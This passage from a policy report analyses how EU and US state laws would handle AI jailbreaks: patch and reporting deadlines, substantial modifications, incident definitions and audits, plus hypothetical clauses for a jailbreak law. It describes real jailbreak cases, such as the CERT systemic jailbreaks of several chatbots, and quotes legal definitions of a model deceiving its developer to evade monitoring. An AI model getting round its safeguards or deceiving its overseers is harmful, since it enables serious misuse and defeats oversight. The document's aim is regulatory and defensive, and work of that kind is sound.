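Under the July guidance, a manufacturer cannot show that it has dealt with a risk just by pointing to the cost of a fix, its commercial strategy or its own tolerance for risk, SCHUTZWERK reports. Nor can it use a vague disclaimer to pass an unsolved design problem on to customers. This part of the guidance covers how much risk may remain in a product, not how quickly to patch it. But if cost alone can't justify leaving a risk in place permanently, it probably can't justify a six-month delay in fixing it.

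The Act is more explicit about when information may be delayed. A manufacturer that has fixed a flaw may hold back the details until users have had a chance to install the update, if publishing them earlier would do more harm than good. The national response team may wait before passing a report to other countries' teams, for example when a fix is due shortly. According to SCHUTZWERK's summary, ENISA's FAQ and guidance on the platform explain how to file the reports and don't add a deadline for fixes.

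### When a patch needs a new assessment

Requiring a full test after every change to a product could delay urgent patches. Under the Act, a changed product has to be assessed again only if the change is a "substantial modification" that could affect its compliance. A security update generally doesn't count as one if it reduces the risk and leaves the product's intended purpose unchanged. An update that increases the risk does count.

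By analogy, the new hacking classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 at the end of June would probably not have required a new assessment, because it was meant to block more attacks. The August update, which relaxed the biology safeguards, might have required one. Anthropic would have had to show that the update did not increase the risk.

A security update can still be a substantial modification if it creates risks that the original risk assessment did not foresee. The Commission made this point in a paragraph it amended after consulting on a draft. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that adds an interface outsiders can reach. Even so, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the final guidance as reducing the burden on routine security fixes, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation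 Guidance*.

Most manufacturers may assess their own products. For firewalls and some other sensitive products, the Act usually requires an outside assessor, called a notified body. The list of these sensitive products includes voice assistants for smart homes but not general-purpose AI models. A notified body that has certified a product's design must keep up with the state of the art, meaning the attacks and defences that specialists know about. If a change suggests that the design may no longer comply, the body must decide whether to investigate further and inform the manufacturer.

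This seems to contradict the earlier point that a flaw discovered in July does not show that a product broke Part I in March. The likely explanation is that a certificate covers a design, while Part I applies to each unit. A laptop that went on the market in March complied, but one of the same design that goes on the market in August must include the patch for the July flaw. The certified design can therefore become unfit for new laptops without making the old ones illegal.

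### Withdrawal, fines and Article 57

If a manufacturer knows or has reason to believe that its product or processes don't meet the requirements of Annex I, it must immediately correct the problem, or withdraw or recall the product, "as appropriate". Withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it brings back units that customers have.

If the national regulator, called a market surveillance authority, has good reason to think that a product presents a significant cybersecurity risk, it must evaluate whether the product complies with the Act. If the product doesn't comply, the authority orders the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it within a reasonable period that the authority may set. A manufacturer can therefore face a deadline of days, set by the authority for the particular flaw. If the manufacturer still does too little, the authority can restrict the product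 or take it off the national market itself.

The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Annex I or of the manufacturer's main duties, including reporting. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €600 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million. Misleading a regulator or notified body can bring a fine of up to €5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

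Under Article 57, the authority can act even when a product and its manufacturer's processes comply with the Act. If it finds that the product still presents a significant cybersecurity risk, together with a risk to people's health or safety, fundamental rights, essential services or another public interest, it must require the manufacturer to take appropriate measures. These must be proportionate to the risk and can include withdrawal or recall. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states what it has done, and the Commission decides whether the measures were justified.

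This power would be useful for jailbreaks because it lets a regulator deal with the danger without first proving that anyone is to blame. Suppose the developer in the March-to-July example reported the jailbreak on time and started work at once, but needed three months to rebuild its safeguards. A regulator with a power like Article 57 could order the developer to limit access to known customers until the safeguards were rebuilt. The developer would lose revenue, but the regulator would not need to accuse it of breaking the law.

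In June 2026 US officials used export controls to do something similar with Fable 5. They did not publish an evaluation, and no outside body had to review the order. Article 57 requires an evaluation before the order and a review after it. This process would be slower, because the Act sets no time limit for the evaluation and a careful one would take far longer than the 90 minutes that Anthropic's side says it had to take the model down. A jailbreak law would probably need to allow short emergency orders that expire unless the regulator completes its evaluation.

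### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak clearly exploits a weakness in a model or its safeguards, but it is harder to say whether it involves a cyber threat. The Act uses the broad definition in the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, under which a cyber threat is anything that could harm computer networks and systems, their users or other people.

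A jailbreak that gets a model to write malicious software fits this definition fairly well, since someone can use the software to attack a computer system. A jailbreak that gets instructions for a chemical weapon fits less well, because the instructions could lead to terrible harm without damaging any computer system. The words "other people" might be enough to include it, though a court could decide that a cybersecurity law doesn't cover chemical weapons.

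A deeper mismatch is that Part I reflects flaws that let an outsider break into a product and harm its user, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker is usually the user and the victim is someone else. For instance, Part I requires products to protect data, commands and programs against manipulation "not authorised by the user", but someone who jailbreaks a model on their own account has authorised the manipulation.

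The Act mentions attacks on AI in Recital 51, part of the explanatory text before the articles. Under this recital, manufacturers of products that are also high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act should consider attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how the AI behaves, including adversarial attacks. That phrase describes an outsider who plants hidden instructions in a web page for someone else's AI assistant to follow, but it poorly describes a paying customer whose prompts get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

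Security specialists have worried less about these distinctions. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, the American clearinghouse for software flaws, handled two jailbreaks through its normal process for vulnerabilities. The center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) gives them the number VU#667211 and lists eight AI services as vulnerable to one and seven to the other, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Almost the same wording worked on all of them. The center rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but warned that a weakness shared by so many services made an attack more likely.

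The center notified most of the developers on 6 March, 50 days before it published on 25 April. It contacted X, which then ran Grok, only on 8 April, 17 days before publication. According to the note, various developers made statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. But the note's list of responses includes a statement only from DeepSeek and records that the other six developers had sent none.

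DeepSeek disagreed that this was a vulnerability in the usual sense. It replied that the model had made up the supposedly secret internal details in the example, so no information had leaked. It called the technique "a traditional jailbreak attack", not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections. The note's list accordingly records DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of the jailbreaks, although the note's main text names DeepSeek among the services that jailbreak affects.

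The disagreement had no legal consequences because the center can't order anyone to fix anything. Under a law with fines, a developer could use DeepSeek's answer as a defence. It could admit that the jailbreak works but argue that no deadline applies because the jailbreak isn't a vulnerability. A jailbreak law should therefore define jailbreaks directly instead of relying on the word "vulnerability".

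### The same model can be inside and outside the law

The Act covers products, and a model that people use only through a website isn't one unless it supports another product. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the July guidance treats software as a product when users obtain it and run it on their own systems, as they do with a phone app, but not when it runs elsewhere and they only access it through a browser.

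But the Act also covers what it calls remote data processing, even when the servers belong to another company. SCHUTZWERK lists three conditions: the processing happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its design. A chatbot's phone app seems to meet all three, because it can't answer questions without the model on the developer's servers.

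| How people use the model | Does the Act probably cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Developer's website, in a browser | No, because users only access software that runs elsewhere |
| Developer's own phone or desktop app | Yes, including the model on the developer's servers |
| Another company's app, which sends requests to the model | It covers the app. The company that makes the app has to check the model as an outside dependency |
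| Free download that earns the developer no money | No, because this is not a commercial activity |
| Commercial download | Yes, if a model's weights count as software |

The last answer is uncertain because the Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that a separate program reads.

If these readings are right, a developer might have to fix a jailbreak for people who use its app but not for people who type the same prompt into its website. In practice it would patch both, since both send requests to the same model. But a developer that offered its model only on a website could avoid the Act altogether. (Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, covers the security of cloud services, including software that people use online.) A jailbreak law would have to cover hosted services explicitly, since hosted models are the ones that developers can patch.

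### What active exploitation would mean

An ordinary flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. This test applies fairly easily to a hosted model, because the system belongs to the developer or its cloud provider, and neither has given anyone permission to jailbreak the model.

The definition of "actively exploited" hardly works for a downloaded model. Criminals who jailbreak a copy on their own computers own the system, so they have the owner's permission. On a literal reading, the jailbreak would never count as actively exploited, however much harm they did with it. If they used the model's output to break into a hospital's network, they would be exploiting a flaw in the hospital's software, not the flaw in the model.

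Malicious users are also difficult to identify. Breaking into a company's server is good evidence of bad intentions, but when someone uses a jailbreak to get a model to write an exploit, the developer's records may look the same whether the user is a criminal, a curious student or a defender testing a repair. The developer would need further evidence, such as a list of stolen passwords in the conversation or repeated questions about how to get into a particular hospital.

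Judging by what is public, none of the jailbreaks of Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 described earlier would have started the 24-hour deadline, because Amazon's researchers, AISI and the private red teams were all testing in good faith. The exemption makes sense for ordinary software, where thousands of researchers find flaws and authorities could not do much with a report on each one. But for the most capable AI models, it would leave the regulator uninformed in the case that caused the emergency in June.

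### Clauses for a jailbreak law

A legislature could keep the structure of the Cyber Resilience Act and change the parts that don't fit. The hypothetical clauses below show how it might do this, and their numbers are only illustrative.

> Clause 1. A jailbreak flaw is a weakness in a model or its safeguards that lets people repeatedly obtain prohibited output that would seriously help them cause severe harm.

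This definition does not depend on whether the attacker is a user or whether anyone attacks a computer system. It would have prevented DeepSeek's objection. The phrase "serious help" excludes jailbreaks that only get answers to harmless questions, but applying it requires a severity scale, and severity is difficult to grade.

> Clause 2. The duties apply to every developer that offers a covered model to the public, whether people download it, install an app or use it online.

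The law would still have to say which models it covers, perhaps by what they can do without safeguards.

> Clause 3. A developer may not release a new version of a model while it knows of a specific, unfixed, high-severity jailbreak flaw.

The word "specific" is important. AISI expected to find more universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and if such general knowledge counted, OpenAI could not have released the model. A more practical test is whether the developer knows of a particular technique it can reproduce.

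The clause applies to a "new version" because a hosted model is not sold in separate units. The Cyber Resilience Act requires each laptop to be free of known exploitable flaws when it goes on the market. If each new subscription were treated like a new laptop, a developer with an unfixed jailbreak would have to turn away new customers while existing ones kept their access. That would achieve little, because attackers could use the accounts they already had.

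> Clause 4. Once a developer confirms a jailbreak flaw, it must reduce the risk without delay and block the technique and its close variants within 30 days. If it neither confirms nor rejects a report within seven days, the same duties begin on the eighth day.

Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, this clause sets an outer limit of 30 days. A fixed limit is easier to justify for hosted AI models because they resemble each other more than printers resemble smart home hubs, and because a developer can patch every user's access at once. The developer must still act "without delay" within the 30 days, since a jailbreak that attackers are using may require action within hours. The regulator would need the power to extend the limit for weaknesses that a narrow patch can't fix.

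Some remedies for ordinary flaws would backfire if used for jailbreaks. A router's manufacturer can publish a warning and a temporary workaround to help its customers, who are the potential victims. An AI developer that warned all its users about an unfixed jailbreak would also be informing the attackers among them. It therefore needs temporary measures it can take on its own, such as checking users' identities or switching off a risky feature.

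Publishing details after the repair is also riskier, because Timm and colleagues found that the mechanism behind a patched jailbreak often still works in a newly written attack. The developer could instead send the details to the regulator and to other developers whose models may have the same weakness. Like researchers' secrecy agreements, this confidentiality should have an end date.

> Clause 5. A developer must warn the regulator within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain that someone has used a jailbreak flaw maliciously, or that a flaw of the highest severity exists. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours, a progress report every 30 days until it has fixed the flaw, and a final report 14 days after the fix. It must also search its records for earlier uses of the technique.

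The clause also covers the most severe flaws, even if only a good-faith tester has found them. The progress reports stop a developer from delaying its reporting by delaying the repair. The duty to search stops it from staying ignorant of attacks, as the European rules arguably allow it to do. However, a developer can search only the records it has kept, and some customers pay for services that store little or nothing, so lawmakers would also have to balance the search against users' privacy.

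> Clause 6. A change that only strengthens safeguards needs no new approval, but one that weakens a safeguard requires a new assessment of the area it affects.

This follows the European rule on substantial modifications, but developers may find it hard to tell which kind of change they have made. A retrained classifier can block the new jailbreak but miss an old one that its predecessor caught. Developers would have to rerun their earlier tests after each patch before claiming that it only strengthened the safeguards. They could release an urgent patch before running these tests, provided they could quickly undo it.

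> Clause 7. The duty to fix lasts for as long as the developer offers the model.

A five-year minimum makes sense for a router that stays in someone's home, but little sense for a hosted model, which nobody can jailbreak once the developer switches it off. The Cyber Resilience Act already lets a manufacturer stop fixing old versions of its software if it has released a substantially modified version that users can move to free of charge and without buying new equipment. An AI developer could do much the same by moving its customers to a newer model.

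This clause works worst for downloadable models. The European rules assume that users want to install security updates, and a product must meet the requirements only if users have installed the necessary ones. People who downloaded a model to misuse it don't want those updates, so for these models the law would have to rely on an assessment before release.

> Clause 8. If a developer has met every duty above but its model still presents a serious risk, the regulator may restrict or suspend access to the model. An order made before the regulator completes an evaluation expires after 14 days.

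Lutnick's letter of 12 June had no expiry date, and the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under this clause, the regulator would have had to finish an evaluation by 26 June or restore users' access.

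## What AI laws already require after release: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

The clauses above are hypothetical, but the EU and three American states have already passed laws that give AI developers duties after release. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems with sensitive uses and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of frontier models, which are trained with a very large amount of computing power. None of these laws sets a maximum attack success rate or a fixed deadline for developers to fix a jailbreak they discover. The laws do set deadlines for reporting incidents, but a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm usually doesn't count as one.

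### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes sorting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk. A recruitment tool built on GPT-5.6 would be high-risk, but a general chatbot usually isn't, even if a jailbreak can get dangerous answers out of it.

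Most of the rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them in July because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The articles on certificates and incident reports kept their earlier dates, but they have little to apply to yet because the postponed part of the Act also defines which systems are high-risk.

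Article 15 of the amended EU AI Act (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their lives. A system that resisted every known attack in March could therefore breach Article 15 in July if a new attack defeats it. The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, by contrast, apply when a product goes on the market.

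The developer's best defence would be to argue that an "appropriate" level of robustness in July does not include resistance to an attack that no specialist had thought of. This argument would be much weaker in September, once the attack was public and other developers had blocked it.

Like the Cyber Resilience Act, Article 15 mainly concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties. It covers a job applicant whose CV manipulates a recruitment tool, but less clearly a recruiter who is authorised to use the tool and jailbreaks it. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements now also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, although it is unclear whether that Act covers jailbreaks.

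Article 20 requires a developer to correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system immediately once it has reason to think the system no longer complies. If the developer learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also investigate at once and inform the authorities, even if no one has been harmed. For example, if a tester found that a jailbreak could make a system that prioritises emergency calls downgrade serious cases, the developer would probably have to tell the authorities.

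The duty to report serious incidents is narrower. Article 73 generally allows 15 days to report, ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but an incident counts only if the system actually led to harm of this kind. The developer must also monitor the system after the sale to check that it still complies. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on planning this monitoring.

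Developers face a patch deadline in days only when a national authority steps in. If the authority evaluates a system and finds that it breaks the AI Act, it must order the developer to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. Article 82, which works much like Article 57 of the Cyber Resilience Act, covers systems that comply but still present a risk. For these systems, the authority chooses the deadline, and the AI Act sets no maximum.

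### Certificates that expire after four or five years

Article 44 limits certificates for high-risk systems to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses in Annex III, according to the online text of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The developer can apply to extend the certificate for further periods under the same limits, and the certifier must then reassess the system.

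Four years between assessments is a long time compared with how quickly jailbreaks appear. If a certifier approved a system in March 2028 and someone broke it that July, the scheduled reassessment could be 44 months away. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards three times in the model's first two months, so after four years a certifier might be assessing a system with few of its original safeguards. An expiry date is useful mainly for catching neglected systems and making certifiers apply up-to-date tests at least occasionally.

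Few systems will need a certificate. Developers assess their own systems for most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment and credit, so they have no certificate that could expire. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, may need an outside certifier.

If a certifier finds between renewals that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline the certifier sets. This rule would matter far more than the renewal date for a newly discovered jailbreak.

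### When a safeguard patch could need a new assessment

Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

A safeguard patch doesn't usually change the system's purpose, so the issue is whether it affects compliance. On a literal reading, even a patch that improves robustness does. The AI Act has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act's rule for security updates that only reduce risk. A regulator probably wouldn't insist on a full reassessment of a patch that only blocks more attacks, but the AI Act doesn't rule one out.

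A developer could state in its original documentation that it will retrain its classifier whenever it confirms a new attack, rerun a fixed set of tests each time, and cancel the update if the classifier blocks more than 1% of legitimate requests. A retrained classifier that passed these tests would be a planned change, so the developer could release it without a new assessment. The plan would not cover replacing the underlying model.

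If an outside certifier approved the system, the developer must tell the certifier before making any change that could affect compliance. The certifier then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This is a sensible check on ordinary updates, but it could delay an urgent patch, and the Act has no general fast track for security fixes.

Under the July amendments, a system on the market before the new dates is exempt from most of the high-risk rules until its developer significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without complying. If someone then finds a jailbreak, retraining a classifier probably wouldn't count as a significant change. Rebuilding the safeguards might, and that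 would bring the tool under the full rules, so the company would have a reason to choose the narrower fix.

### An EU duty to correct reported circumvention

One part of the AI Act deals directly with people getting past safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and, under some conditions, general image generators.

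A general system is illegal if people can predictably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification, and if it lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent misuse and "to correct observed or reported misuse". Under the explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. When somebody reports a way around them, the developer should take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system.

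Under these rules, if the safeguards were state of the art and nobody could reasonably have foreseen an attack discovered later, the developer would break the law only by failing to correct the problem afterwards. What counts as reasonable also depends on how the developer distributes the system, so developers who release their models openly and can't patch the copies would have to do less.

This is the closest the AI Act comes to a general duty to patch jailbreaks, and legislators may have found it easier to write for images than for hacking or weapons. A single prohibited image is harmful in itself, whereas someone has to judge how useful a page of chemistry or a piece of exploit code would be to an attacker.

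The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models, enforces the ban when the same company develops both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It can set a deadline for compliance and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company is late. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could pay up to about €1.4 million a day. Daily penalties suit patches well because a developer that has already missed the deadline still saves money by finishing sooner.

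### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The EU AI Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU, must test them adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

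The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. The Safety and Security chapter requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaking. Like the draft, the final code sets no numerical standard for robustness.

Before releasing a model, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must also name foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. A developer might write that its conclusion depends on nobody having published a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. If someone later publishes one, the developer has to update the report and reassess the risks.

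The same duty applies more generally whenever the developer has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined its justification. Learning that a safeguard is much weaker than the tests suggested would normally qualify, as would a development showing that the original tests no longer predict the model's real-world performance. An attack discovered later fits the second description very well.

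The code requires the developer to complete this update within a reasonable time but sets no number of days. The developer then has five working days to send it to the AI Office. A developer that took six weeks over the update might not tell the AI Office about the jailbreak until seven weeks after learning of it. But if the developer causes the problem by changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must carry out the full risk process before releasing a model or significantly updating one.

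An update is also due at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, but the developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, behaviour and means of access haven't changed. The six-month rule might therefore not require an update after the July jailbreak. In that case, an update would depend on the developer recognising that its justification has failed.

If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, as necessary. The code leaves the choice to the developer at first, and a developer that decides the risk is still acceptable can keep the model available while it works on a patch.

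For serious incidents, the code does set deadlines. They run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

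The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the first two deadlines, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also gives the first. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the duties to track, report and correct incidents last for the model's entire lifecycle.

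A severe jailbreak that has caused no harm doesn't fit easily into any row of the table. The second row is the closest, but a tester who gets a model to write malicious software has not breached anyone's security. The classification is open to some argument, because Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The Model Report is a more reliable way to inform the regulator, although it is slower and the developer judges for itself whether an update is due.

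### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The Commission can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

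The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk without proving that the developer broke a rule. It could demand better safeguards against a July jailbreak even if the developer had done everything properly in March. These powers are four months old, and the Commission has not yet used them in a decision that shows how it would handle such a case.

### Three American laws with nearly the same definitions

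California adopted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) before New York and Illinois adopted similar laws. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

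All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", but deadlines vary.

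| Law | In effect from | Deadline for reporting an incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovering it |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |

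The starting dates come from Goodwin; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White; and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Each state requires the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The New York and Illinois wording makes it harder for a developer to delay the reporting deadline by putting off a decision about whether an incident occurred. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that a safety incident has occurred, even if it has not formally confirmed one.

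### Why a jailbreak without victims isn't a reportable incident

Suppose a tester shows a developer a universal jailbreak that reliably gets a model to give expert-level instructions for a biological weapon, and nobody has misused it. Whether the developer must report it depends on whether it fits one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, which are the same in California, New York and Illinois.

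The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is a loss of control over the model that causes death or injury. All three require actual harm, so the tester's jailbreak doesn't qualify.

The fourth kind requires no harm and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In an ordinary jailbreak, however, the user gets around the safeguards. A lawyer might argue that the definition covers a jailbroken model that disguises its answers from the developer's monitoring. But there is an exception for evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, which could exclude a tester's demonstration.

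So none of the three states would normally require a report. Even the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. California's law was in force when Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, but under these definitions Anthropic had no duty to tell the state.

California's legislators deliberately narrowed the law. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists an amendment that limits certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The trade-off is similar to that of the Cyber Resilience Act's exemption for good-faith testing.

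Some jailbreaks used for hacking may fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk even if they cause great damage. For a cyberattack to count, the model has to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used a jailbroken model to break into a bank and directed it at every step, the developer could argue that this condition wasn't met. The condition doesn't apply to biological and other mass-casualty weapons, where the model only has to provide expert-level help. In either case, the harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

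The definition is stricter than Anthropic's draft severity scale in one respect. It excludes information that the public can get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not escape the law by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers. On the draft scale, this would reduce the jailbreak's capability gain to zero.

Employees can still tell the government about a jailbreak that has not yet caused harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's whistleblower provisions, which cover staff who work on catastrophic risks. The developer may not retaliate if these employees tell the state attorney general that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. This helps when a company is hiding a serious weakness, but the law doesn't require employees to report it, and it doesn't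 protect outside researchers who have signed secrecy agreements.

The states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that kept advertising its safeguards as unbroken after confirming the tester's jailbreak could violate this rule, but it could comply by saying nothing about them.

### A developer's own promises become enforceable

California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework up to $1 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer promises in its framework to fix severe jailbreaks within 14 days, that promise becomes a legal deadline, even though legislators didn't set it.

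All three laws also let the developer modify its framework, including any deadline in it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that realised on day ten that it would miss its 14-day deadline could extend it to 60 days and publish the change almost a month later. No one has tested whether the new deadline would apply to a jailbreak the developer already knew about. A regulator might well argue that it shouldn't, but the laws contain no such rule.

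Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include their risk assessments in the report. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A jailbreak discovered after release doesn't require a new transparency report, because the developer hasn't released a new or substantially modified model.

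New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years, or sooner if the details change. Renewal resembles recertification, but the statement identifies the company, its addresses, its owners and its contact people. It doesn't cover how well the model resists attack, so renewing it wouldn't reveal a jailbreak. Pozza and colleagues note that the office in charge of the law can also issue rules, which may let New York ask for more information.

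### Illinois's annual audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster says it is the first state to do so. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety, and can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

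The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An audit of this kind could catch several of the failures described earlier. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside testers will confirm every patch for a severe jailbreak. An auditor could find from the records that, for one patch, the developer had sent the testers a version that didn't work, as happened with AISI and GPT-5.5. The auditor could also find reports that nobody had read, if the framework required the developer to read them.

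But the law doesn't require the auditor to attack the model. The audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer could receive a clean report while a new universal jailbreak was circulating. If someone discovers a jailbreak in March, a month after the audit, almost a year may pass before an auditor reviews the company's response. Annual audits are better for detecting habitually late patching than for getting a particular jailbreak fixed.

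### Resistance to attack or obedience to a framework

| Rules | What an authority or auditor judges | Must the developer report a severe jailbreak before any harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Whether the system has an appropriate level of robustness | Yes, if it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| AI Act, ban on intimate and child abuse imagery | Whether safeguards are adequate and the developer corrects reported misuse | No specific duty |
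| AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Both the safeguards and the developer's own framework | Not as an incident, but it may have to update its Model Report |
| California and New York | Whether the developer follows its framework and reports truthfully | No |
| Illinois | The same, with an independent auditor from 2028 | No |

The difference matters most when a developer promises little. Suppose two developers in California learn of equally severe jailbreaks on the same day. The first has promised in its framework to fix such flaws within 14 days, and takes 20. The second has promised only to respond "as appropriate", and takes 90. The first has broken its framework and could face a fine, while the second probably hasn't, although its model stayed vulnerable more than four times as long. New York requires frameworks to describe the developer's approach "in detail", which may rule out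 the vaguest promises, but it doesn't require the approach to be ambitious.

The second developer would have more to worry about in the EU, because the Commission could evaluate its model and demand stronger safeguards after a few weeks, regardless of what the framework promised. To do so, the Commission would have to decide how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough, a decision the state laws leave to developers.

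## Certified security chips: what periodic recertification catches and misses

Security chips already have a numerical standard for how much resistance is enough. The chips in bank cards, identity cards and passports store secret keys and use them to prove that the card or passport is genuine. A chip has to protect its keys even from an attacker who has physical access to it. In the EU, a chip's certificate usually lasts up to five years, about as long as a certificate under the AI Act, and the manufacturer needs a new assessment to extend it. In 2017 and again in 2024, outside researchers broke certified chips from Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers, by exploiting flaws that the certification tests had missed.

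### How a laboratory scores an attack

Laboratories test these chips under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The manufacturer lists the threats its product should withstand. An independent laboratory then attacks the product, and a certification body reviews the results and decides whether to issue a certificate.

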